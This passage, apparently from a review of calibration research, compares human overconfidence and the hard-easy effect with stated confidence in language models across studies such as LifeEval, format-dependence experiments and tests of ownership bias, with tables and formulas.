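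They also tried to remove the artefacts from the 17 random samples their own laboratory had collected, where the slope was 0.63. Correcting for the ends of the scale lowered it to 0.41. To correct for the shared term, they measured difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half, so that a lucky run could not affect both measures. This correction alone lowered the slope to 0.42. The two together lowered it to 0.20, which is not reliably different from zero.

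On the US states, they replied that when half the answers are right and the scale begins at 50%, the overconfidence score cannot be negative. Overconfidence on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a bias. Better evidence would be overconfidence on randomly selected questions of which more than 75% were answered correctly, but they found no study with a significant result of that kind.

These results undermine the view that people are generally biased in judging their own knowledge, but they leave some room for a real effect. The final slope has a margin of error of ±0.27, so the true value could be near 0.5. Juslin and colleagues warned that the errors in successive corrections may add up, and limited their conclusion to general-knowledge questions with two options. Other psychologists were not persuaded. Keren, for instance, had written in 1997 that a purely statistical explanation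 could be ruled out because enough studies with carefully randomised questions had found overconfidence.

When Juslin and colleagues plotted overconfidence against mean confidence instead of accuracy in the same review, the slope almost disappeared. On random questions, people who were confident on average were right about as often as they claimed. We would expect this from the theory of sensible guesses under ignorance, in which a person's stated confidence can be reliable for someone who sees nothing else, yet still look too high on every test that turns out to be hard.

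### Eleven language models on six tests

Michael and colleagues tested whether language models also show the hard-easy effect. The gap between confidence and accuracy was nine points overall, but it varied widely from test to test. The table shows averages across the eleven models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Test | Answers right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
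| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 points |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the other four. On the reading questions, GPT-o3 got 98% right but had a mean confidence of only 76%. A model can therefore have high average confidence and still be underconfident, if the questions are easy enough.

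Llama 3.1 70B comes very close to the constant judge. On the four tests with ordinary questions and answers, its mean confidence stayed between 86% and 95%, while its accuracy ranged from 38% to 95%. A line through those four results has a hard-easy slope of 0.98.

Four of the models solved about 96% of the logic puzzles, and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. The weaker group's confidence was not correspondingly lower. GPT-4o got 36% right with a mean confidence of 86%, whereas GPT-o3 got 97% right with a mean confidence of 82%, so someone who compared their confidence would have trusted the less accurate model.

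Still, these six tests differ in more than difficulty. Some have two options and others five, some come with a passage to read, and in HaluEval the researchers supplied the answers and made about half of them false. Overconfidence also does not follow accuracy exactly across the table. Isolating the effect of difficulty requires questions that are alike in every other way.

### Difficulty set by a life table

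Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, their test about ages at death, for this purpose. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model's guess counts as correct if it falls within a set margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth. Widening the margin makes the question easier and changes nothing else. The model sees the margin, so it has the information it needs to adjust its confidence.

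The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance q that someone who has reached a given age will die at that age. To die at age i, a person who is now a years old must first survive every year from a to i − 1. The chance that a guess k is within r years is the sum over all the ages that count as close enough:

p = Σ (from i = k − r to k + r) Sᵢ × qᵢ

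Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

In an example with invented round figures, a person aged 98 has a 30% chance of dying at 98, a 30% chance of dying at 99 if they reach that age, and a 40% chance of dying at 100 if they reach that age. The overall chances are 0.30 for 98, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for 99, and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196 for 100. These add up to 0.706, so a guess of 99 with a margin of one year has a 70.6% chance of being close enough.

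For each question, the life table also gives the best possible guess and its chance of success, and the researchers define difficulty as one minus that chance. This design avoids many of the problems in the research on people. The score is an exact probability, so a lucky run of answers can't create a hard-easy effect. Difficulty comes from the life table and doesn't depend on the model's performance. There are also no trick questions, in which a normally reliable cue fails.

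The effect still appeared. With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%. Widening the margin from one year to 20 therefore raised the true chance by 82 points but confidence by only 46.

The limits of the scale at 0% and 100% do not explain this. If a model's internal judgements were accurate, but it stated them with random errors as large as those estimated for people and could not go below zero, an average of 9.6% would rise to about 12%, far short of 34%. At the other end, the same errors would lower 92% to about 90%, but the models stated 80.5%.

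Individual models differed enormously. The table shows each model's hard-easy slope, which Michael and colleagues found by fitting a line to overconfidence against difficulty. They sorted the models into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and chat models.

| Model | Type | Mean true chance | Mean confidence | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
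| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 |
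| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3's slope of 0.996 is almost exactly that of a judge who gives the same answer every time. Making a question easier had practically no systematic effect on its confidence. The chat models averaged 0.73, which means that their confidence rose by roughly a quarter of a point for each point by which the true chance rose. The reasoning models averaged 0.17, so theirs rose by more than four-fifths of a point. (The conversion is approximate, because it assumes that a model's guesses are about as good as the best possible ones.)

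Most models' guesses were nearly as good as possible. The best possible guesses would have had a mean chance of 56.8% of being right, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 53%. Claude Haiku 3's guesses of age at death were almost as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the two models differ mainly in the confidence they stated. Perhaps the chat models had learned the typical age at death but not how widely ages at death vary. Even so, recognizing that a guess is more likely to be right within 20 years than within one doesn't require a life table.

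Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were overconfident by similar amounts, 11 and 10 points, but Llama's slope was 0.94 and Gemini's was 0.19. Subtracting ten points from every confidence score would help Gemini far more than Llama, whose scores would still be much too high on hard questions. Llama's mean confidence of 60% also shows that a model can be insensitive to difficulty without its confidence being near the top of the scale.

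Some of the reasoning models may have done better partly because they had memorized values from the life tables, which are public. When Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning, it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from GPT-o3, but in almost none of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4 itself. On the answers with no sign of the tables, Sonnet 3.7's slope was 0.177 and Sonnet 4's was 0.264, both far below the chat models' average of 0.73, so memory can't be the whole reason reasoning models did better. The other three reasoning models had only 35 to 45 such answers, too few to draw much from.

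### Where models and people part ways

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three models with the people in Moore and Healy's study. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, in groups of ten as in the original study. They could not obtain the original questions, so the models and the people took similar but not identical tests.

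The models, like the people, were overconfident on hard sets, and some were underconfident on easy ones. But their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When Llama 3 70B gave an answer and a confidence together, it got 67% of the high-school chemistry questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.207, and 30.6% of the expert chemistry questions right, with an ECE of 0.507. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, the model's mean confidence was about 88% on the first set and 81% on the second. Accuracy fell by 36 points and confidence by about six, which implies a slope of roughly 0.8 points of overconfidence per point of accuracy lost. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives roughly 0.8.

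Labels such as "college level" also predict models' accuracy poorly. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 52% of college physics questions correctly, compared with 49% of high-school physics questions. A model that based its confidence on how hard a question looks to people would therefore sometimes be less confident where it is more accurate.

Xu and colleagues then tried asking for the confidence separately. In one prompt, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. In another prompt, it answered them. For GPT-4o, this lowered the ECE on expert chemistry from 0.485 to 0.161. Averaged over all nine combinations of subject and level, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.232 to 0.132, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.332 to 0.138. (These averages are recalculated from the nine separate results, because the paper's own table appears to have swapped the two models'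 averages.)

The change from single answers to a count out of ten seems to explain only part of the improvement. Leaving out the answers seems to account for about half of it, because when Xu and colleagues had the models answer ten questions and then estimate their score, GPT-4o's ECE on expert chemistry was still 0.306. People also judge counts differently from single answers. The Konstanz students who were 14 points overconfident about single answers were off by only about one answer in 50 when they estimated how many they had got right.

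On easy questions, however, calibration got worse. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right under either method, but its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171 when it estimated its score in advance, mainly because it had become underconfident. Any method that lowers confidence across the board helps on hard tests and hurts on easy ones, unless it also makes confidence more responsive to difficulty. The researchers report that GPT-4o's confidence did become more responsive, while the other two models' confidence still varied relatively little with difficulty.

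In another experiment, Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert in the subject, as a layman or as a randomly chosen person. The models' stated confidence went up for the expert and down for the layman, but their accuracy hardly changed. In a human expert, higher confidence would usually come with more right answers.

### Does the likeness point to a shared cause?

Michael and colleagues think the parallel between the hard-easy effect in models and in human judgement helps explain where the effect comes from. In their view, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy in both cases, so it responds too weakly to difficulty. This description is fair, but it does little to identify a common cause. By Merkle's condition, careless judges and judges whose confidence never changes also show the effect, and even perfect judges can. Finding it in both people and models shows only that their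 confidence changes less than their accuracy does.

The slopes for people and chat models are also less alike than they may look. The slope for people on chosen questions was 0.72, and the average for chat models on LifeEval was 0.73. But the human figure is affected by luck in the share of right answers and by a scale that starts at 50%, and LifeEval has neither. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for such things, the slope for people on random questions fell to about 0.2, which is closer to that of the reasoning models. Even this comparison is loose, since one figure comes from general-knowledge questions and the other from questions about life expectancy. Michael and colleagues did not give LifeEval to people. Doing so would test whether people are less sensitive to difficulty than the better models.

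Some of the explanations for human overconfidence can be checked against the models. Misleading questions probably inflate overconfidence on some model tests, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose filter was an extreme form of the selection that Gigerenzer and colleagues described. But selection can't explain the strong effect on LifeEval, which didn't select questions this way. Random error in stating the number can't explain much there either, since ten of the eleven models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. The strength and weight explanation remains possible. A model's confidence might reflect how typical its guess is but not how narrow the margin is, though no one seems to have tested this.

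Rounding may be better evidence of a common source, because a shared preference for round numbers doesn't follow from arithmetic. The chat models gave a multiple of five in 91% of their LifeEval answers, and the reasoning models did so in 61%. People also prefer round numbers, and Michael and colleagues suggest that models learned the habit by imitating them. A judge can be insensitive to difficulty without rounding, so rounding needs a separate explanation, and human writing is a plausible one.

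A model that states 95% confidence in almost every answer will be overconfident on hard questions and about right, or slightly underconfident, on easy ones, because its stated confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The hard-easy effect is then a result of uniformly high confidence, so it can't explain it. Differences between models are more informative. Claude Haiku 3 and DeepSeek-R1 made about equally good guesses about when people die, but only one of them lowered its confidence when the question became harder.

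## How the form of the question changes stated confidence

People's overconfidence depends on the form of a question as well as its difficulty. With the same knowledge, a person can look well calibrated in one format and badly overconfident in another, which psychologists call format dependence. If models show it too, their high stated confidence may come partly from how researchers ask for it.

### Producing a range and judging one

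*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses a banker's forecast of next year's interest rate to show that two question formats can ask for the same belief. Someone can ask the banker for a range that is 90% certain to contain the rate, or name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall inside it. A consistent banker would give matching answers, but people's answers to the two formats generally don't match.

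Earlier research, including a 1999 paper by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, found that average overconfidence is close to zero when people choose between two answers and state a confidence from 50% to 100%. Overconfidence is slight when they judge a single statement on a scale from 0% to 100%, and extreme when they give a range that should contain the true value. Of the ranges that people call 100% certain, often only about 40% contain the true value.

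Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments designed to avoid the statistical artefacts that complicate the hard-easy effect. People showed little overall overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when they gave ranges for their answers. Overconfidence varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty.

People's ranges miss the truth too often partly because the widths are inconsistent. Suppose a person's errors follow a bell curve and their 90% ranges have the right width on average, but half the ranges are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide. The narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, showed that such variation contributes to overconfidence, but that the main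 cause is ranges that are systematically too narrow. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On the same bell curve, 90% ranges that narrow would contain the truth 49% of the time.

Hansson and colleagues offer an explanation of why people make their ranges too narrow. Suppose someone who doesn't know the population of Burma recalls the populations of three other Asian countries, and gives the range from the smallest to the largest as certain to contain Burma's. If nothing sets Burma apart from the other three, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four countries. It falls inside the range only if it ranks second or third. With n recalled countries, the chance is

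P(inside the range) = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

For three countries this is 50%, which matches what Hansson and colleagues found when they simulated the process with United Nations figures for 188 countries. The 40% that people typically achieve corresponds to between two and three recalled examples. Narrower ranges also miss the true value too often. With four examples, a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value has only a 34% chance, because a small sample tends to be less spread out than the population and is often off-centre.

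People avoid most of this overconfidence when they judge a range that someone else has named. If half of all Asian countries fall inside the range, then on average about half of the countries a person recalls will too, however few they are. The person's estimate may be far off on a single question, but it has little tendency to be too high. On this account, people accurately describe what they remember, and their only mistake is treating a handful of examples as representative. Juslin, Winman and Hansson later developed the idea in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007).

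To test the prediction, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students produce 120 ranges each for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty. Another 20 students judged the same ranges. The judges were overconfident by about ten points, significantly less than the students who had produced the ranges. When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two more experiments, in which judging ranges almost eliminated overconfidence.

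The remaining ten points are more than the simulation predicts. Hansson and colleagues suggest that different people tend to recall the same countries. If a judge recalled exactly the countries the producer had used, all of them would fall inside a range meant to be certain, and the judge would be just as overconfident as the producer.

### Human effects that researchers have tested in models

Both the Konstanz students and GPT-4o were less overconfident when asked how many answers they got right in total than when asked about single answers.

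For ranges, models have been tested only in a format close to the judging one, in which people do fairly well. In LifeEval, models stated the probability that the true age at death fell within a set margin of their guess. Nobody seems to have had a model produce a range for a given probability and then judge that same range. LifeEval's questions would suit this experiment.

If the explanation from small samples is right, a model that produces a range and then judges it should be similarly overconfident both times, unless random variation in its output works like a fresh act of recall. The model draws on the same network for both tasks, much like two people who recall identical countries. If it were far better calibrated when judging than when producing, the difference would probably have another cause.

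### Changing the scale

Most prompts that ask a model for its confidence ask for a number from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the choice of scale matters by giving six models roughly 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0 to 100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

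Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of its answers and was right in 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all questions, so a confidence of 100 carried almost no information about whether an answer was correct. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for the same model. If all the answers came from a single test, the three percentages would allow an AUROC of at most 0.57. The figures are averages over three tests, but averaging seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the paper's finer comparisons deserve some caution.

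To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted every confidence to a value between 0 and 1 and measured discrimination at a high cut-off. Let H be the share of right answers with confidence above the cut-off, and F the share of wrong answers above it. Then

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If right and wrong answers exceed the cut-off equally often, meta-d′ is zero. Dividing it by a baseline called d′, which adjusts for the difficulty of the test, gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence uses all the information available about whether the answers are right.

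| Model | Most common value (0–100 scale) | Share of answers | M-ratio, 0–5 | M-ratio, 0–20 | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51.2% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
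| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 55.8% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

All six models had their highest M-ratio on the scale from 0 to 20, as did Llama 3 8B, which Dai and Wang added for this comparison. The gain over the usual scale of 0 to 100 was between 0.03 and 0.08. The coarser scale need not lose any information, because about nine in ten answers on the usual scale were multiples of five, and each multiple of five corresponds to a whole number from 0 to 20. Still, the gain is small, and a higher M-ratio does not mean that the models stated lower confidence, because the measure is designed to exclude the overall level of confidence.

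Starting the scale at 60 made discrimination much worse. The prompt explained that 60 now meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, so a model that was 50% sure should have answered 80. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points on the usual scale but only about three on the new one. They would have covered about five if the model had converted its usual numbers correctly, and still about 12 if it had kept using them unchanged. For Qwen3 30B, the spread shrank from about eight points to one. Both models' answers therefore crowded closer together near the top than they would have if the models had ignored the new instructions.

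This scale superficially resembles the 50% to 100% scale that psychologists use for two-choice questions. There, 50% is the chance of guessing correctly, whereas a model told that 60 means no confidence has to give familiar numbers an arbitrary new meaning.

Models also gave mostly round numbers even when the scale contained few of them. Dai and Wang tried a scale from 3 to 38, on which only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. Those seven made up between 58% and 68% of each model's answers. Some models often gave numbers outside the range, and 21% of Qwen3 30B's answers were clearly outside it.

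Dai and Wang used greedy decoding, but it does not seem to be the main reason for the rounding. At a temperature of 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 88% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. The advantage of the 0–20 scale also stayed the same in the two models they retested this way.

### Words, numbers and "I don't know"

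A model can also express doubt in its wording or by declining to answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared these options using 450 short stories, each with a yes-or-no question. In a typical story, an object is in one of three boxes, and the text rules out one or two of them. The reader can work out where the object is only if the text rules out two.

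The researchers put each story to Qwen3 4B in three forms. In one, the model completed a sentence about the object, where it could write "is" or "might be". In another, it could answer that it did not know. In the third, it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. The model consistently expressed certainty when the story justified it. When the story did not, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when completing the sentence, 27% when it could say that it did not know, and 80% when rating its confidence.

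However, the three prompts differ in more than words and digits. For the sentence, the researchers supplied the first words, so the model only had to continue with a suitable verb. The abstention prompt included an instruction for when the answer was impossible to determine. The numeric prompt had no such instruction, and the model had to state its confidence without first writing an answer. A 5 could even mean that the model was sure the question had no definite answer. The study also covers only one small model, which did not reason before replying.

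Replacing numbers with words may therefore matter less than letting the model express doubt as part of its answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own work on several qualities and found that the ratings held up when a scale of words replaced the numbers. In both versions, the models gave a separate rating after finishing their answer. The box stories required no separate rating because the answer was a choice between "is" and "might be".

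Verbal scales can also fail for simpler reasons, such as a flawed prompt. Cacioli, whose seven small models nearly all gave numbers close to 100, also tried a scale of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In his numeric prompt, he told the models that they were answering trivia questions and should state a percentage after the answer. In the verbal prompt, he told them to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, with no reasoning or explanation. This was a system prompt, which comes before the question, so there was no answer above it, and it contained no instruction to give one.

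With the verbal scale, five of the seven models got between 0.2% and 4.2% of the questions right, compared with between 59% and 76% with the numeric prompt. They probably named a category and left out the answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 65% right among the replies that Cacioli's program could read, but the program could read only 31% of them. None of the models passed his validity screen with the verbal scale. As Cacioli notes, this is a failure of one particular prompt. It isn't evidence against verbal scales in general, but it does show that asking for confidence can change the answers as well as the stated confidence.

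### When the prompt decides which measure looks better

The wording of a prompt also affects token-probability confidence, which complicates any comparison with stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model wrote a short answer and a probability in response to a prompt taken from Tian and colleagues.

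Kim and Kang then kept every answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they used the geometric mean, which prevents long answers from scoring low merely because they are long:

token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, for example, gets a score of 0.6.

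| | After the bare question | After the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of the token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

For the same answers from the same models, stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities read after the prompt that produced the answers. In eight of the 20 combinations, the choice of prompt changed which measure had the better AUROC by more than chance would explain. The same was true of ECE in eight combinations.

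Most of the change came from the instruction. Moving the word "Answer" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. When Kim and Kang instead told the model to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, the average advantage of stated confidence disappeared. A chat model given only a question would probably start its reply with a full sentence. The probability of a one-word answer would then reflect the expected style of the reply as well as the model's belief about the facts.

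The effect on expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how many answers the model gets right. The token score was usually lower than accuracy after the bare question, and it was higher than accuracy after the full prompt in all 20 combinations. Reading the score after the full prompt usually gave better calibration when a model got more than half of the answers right, but never when it got fewer than half right.

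The problem was much smaller on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a letter, where the same measure always had the better AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI used the probabilities of answer letters in their early comparisons of base and tuned models, so this objection probably affects those comparisons less than it affects studies with free-text answers.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written. Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, sometimes using two correct forms of the same answer from TriviaQA's answer key. The standard form got 11 points more confidence than the first alternative on the list. That is about twice the average gap between a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question, which was six points across the four tests. The models gave both answers equal confidence in 46% of these right-wrong pairs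 and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. Counting ties as half, they rated the correct answer higher 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They did give low confidence, 18% on average, to answers of an obviously unsuitable kind.

### Asking about effort or ability

If asking a model for its "confidence" tends to produce a high number, asking a different question might produce a more useful rating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort the task had required, and its ability to do the task. A high effort rating counted as a prediction of failure.

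For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right from wrong answers better than confidence did. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the best of the seven ratings for each model, the AUROC was seven to ten points higher on average than with confidence alone. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. But effort also improved predictions when they added it to a statistical model that already included confidence, so it contains information that confidence lacks. Questions about feelings, such as how pleasant the task was, added almost nothing.

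Part of this advantage comes from comparing the new questions with a very plain request for confidence. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89. Its confidence ratings matched that when the model first had to list its four best guesses, and almost matched it when the model rated each step of its solution. For the two open models in this comparison, one Qwen and one Llama, effort ratings had a much higher AUROC than confidence ratings under every prompt.

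Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings are better calibrated and less optimistic than stated confidence. This result is harder to interpret because an effort rating is not a probability. An effort rating of 3 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance of success, so any figure for overconfidence depends on how the researchers convert effort into probability, though the evidence on discrimination does not.

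Effort ratings were most informative on reasoning tasks. On tasks that mainly require recalling a fact, ratings of confidence and ability were more often the most informative, perhaps because recalling a fact correctly takes no more effort than recalling it wrongly. This suggests effort ratings might have helped less on trivia questions like Cacioli's.

In a final experiment, the models could decline hard questions after reflecting on their chances. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 32% of the questions it answered right with no instruction to reflect, 35% after reflecting on its confidence, and 39% after reflecting on the effort required. Llama 3.3 70B gained nothing from reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% in every condition, even though its ratings before the task became more informative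 when it considered effort or ability.

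## Why models rate their own answers too highly

In an ordinary conversation, an assistant rates an answer it has just written, so its confidence could be high partly because the answer is its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on their six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

### Tuning and the chat format

A tuned model normally receives its text in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies, while a base model receives plain text. The usual comparison between them therefore changes both the network and the format. To separate their effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the tuned models MMLU questions in both formats and read the probabilities of the answer letters.

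The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with plain text, and 0.220 for the tuned models in the chat format. On average, tuning added 13 points and the format added just under three. But in Llama 3.1 70B the format added slightly more than tuning did (2.9 points against 2.2), while in Qwen3 4B tuning added 20 points and the format almost nothing. The two prompts also differed a little in wording, so the markers may not account for all of the format's effect.

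These figures seem to describe only the answer each model favoured. The researchers write that they scored all four options, but Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right. At that accuracy, four probabilities that add up to at most 100% could not produce a Brier score as high as the reported 0.416.

### The same answer from the assistant or the user

In the next test, the researchers did score all four options. In one version, they inserted each option into the conversation as if the assistant had already chosen it, then asked how confident the model was in "your answer". In the other, they put the option below the question in the user's message and asked about "the answer". They measured confidence using P(True), a percentage and seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

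The models gave the same option more confidence when it appeared as the assistant's answer. The difference averaged 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. It ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages to 46 for Qwen3 30B with phrases. GPT-5.2's differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. On three sets of questions without listed options, the six open models' average differences were between 8 and 20 points.

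Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with the user, should instead lead the model to favour the user's answer. The researchers suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, because otherwise it would have given a different one.

That inference is often sound. In the chat format, these models chose the right option between 58% and 83% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model should be more confident in an answer it really chose than in an option of unknown origin. In this test, though, the researchers attributed every option to the assistant, including the three wrong ones, so the attribution carried no information. The effect is therefore an error here, but we can't use its size to estimate how far models overrate answers they really did choose.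 Some of the effect may also come from the change in wording between "your answer" and "the answer".

### Presenting the answer as the user's

The finding suggests a simple remedy, in which a program copies the model's answer into a user message and asks the model for its confidence there. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) over the six models.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
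|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain text | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer shown as the assistant's | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

The remedy reduces the error by 18 points for percentages and 26 points for phrases, without retraining. However, three-quarters of the answers in this test are wrong, so any method that lowers confidence in every answer will appear to work. Cutting the confidence in every option from 85% to 67% would also remove 18 points of error, but it would give the user no new information and could do harm on easy questions. The remedy also lowered ECE on the three sets without listed options, by 6 to 18 points on average, which is somewhat reassuring.

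The gain with phrases is probably less reliable than it looks. Qwen3 4B answered 73% of the questions correctly, yet its phrases had a Brier score of 0.060 when the answers came from the user. If it had rated its own choice "very high" and the other options "very low", it would have scored about 0.135. To reach 0.060, its ratings would have to reflect more knowledge than its answers did.

The remedy also leaves much of the overconfidence uncorrected. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their total ranged from 198% to 315% across methods when the options appeared as the assistant's, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

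### Base models already state poor percentages

In the top row of the table, the base models had an ECE between 0.17 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.52 (Gemma 3 27B) when asked for a percentage. The same networks had an average ECE of 0.096 with P(True). So even before instruction tuning, the models gave unreliable percentages although their probabilities were fairly reliable. Nearly two-thirds of the tuned models' error in the chat format was already present in the base models, so preference training and the other tuning stages can't have created all of it.

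Exactly a quarter of the rated answers are right, so mean confidence can be at most 25% plus the ECE. That limit is 64% for the average base model and 86% for the average tuned model in the chat format. The base models' ratings did not cluster near the top of the scale, or at least not as much as the tuned models' did. Base models already had far too much confidence in wrong options, and tuning raised confidence further.

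These percentages are hard to compare with what users see because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't let the model write a number freely. For each number from 0 to 100, they took its log-probability, subtracted the log-probability it had in a prompt without the question, and then picked the number with the highest result. They did this because models favour short labels, but the subtraction would also remove part of any tendency to write "95" whatever the question. They may therefore have underestimated how strongly the tuned models' ratings cluster near the top of the scale, and the procedure may also have affected the base models' numbers. Zhang and colleagues, who showed base models two solved examples with middling confidences, found a lower ECE of 0.191, though they used different tasks and didn't have the models rate every option.

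### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

If a model is confident in whatever appears as its own answer, the content of the answer may matter little. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They collected up to 30 answers to the same trivia question, or the listed options of a multiple-choice question, and placed each in turn before the confidence rating. They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible ratings after one answer, P, and after another, Q. With M as the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

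JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. The values clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Seo and colleagues counted anything up to 0.1 as similar, which is a loose threshold. For example, if a model gives the top rating with 90% probability after one answer and 60% after another, and otherwise gives the next rating down, the divergence is only 0.06.

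In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless filler tokens and asked for the confidence again. The ratings stayed high even though there was no answer left to rate. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that models gave correct answers barely more confidence than plausible wrong ones, though they rated obviously unsuitable answers lower.

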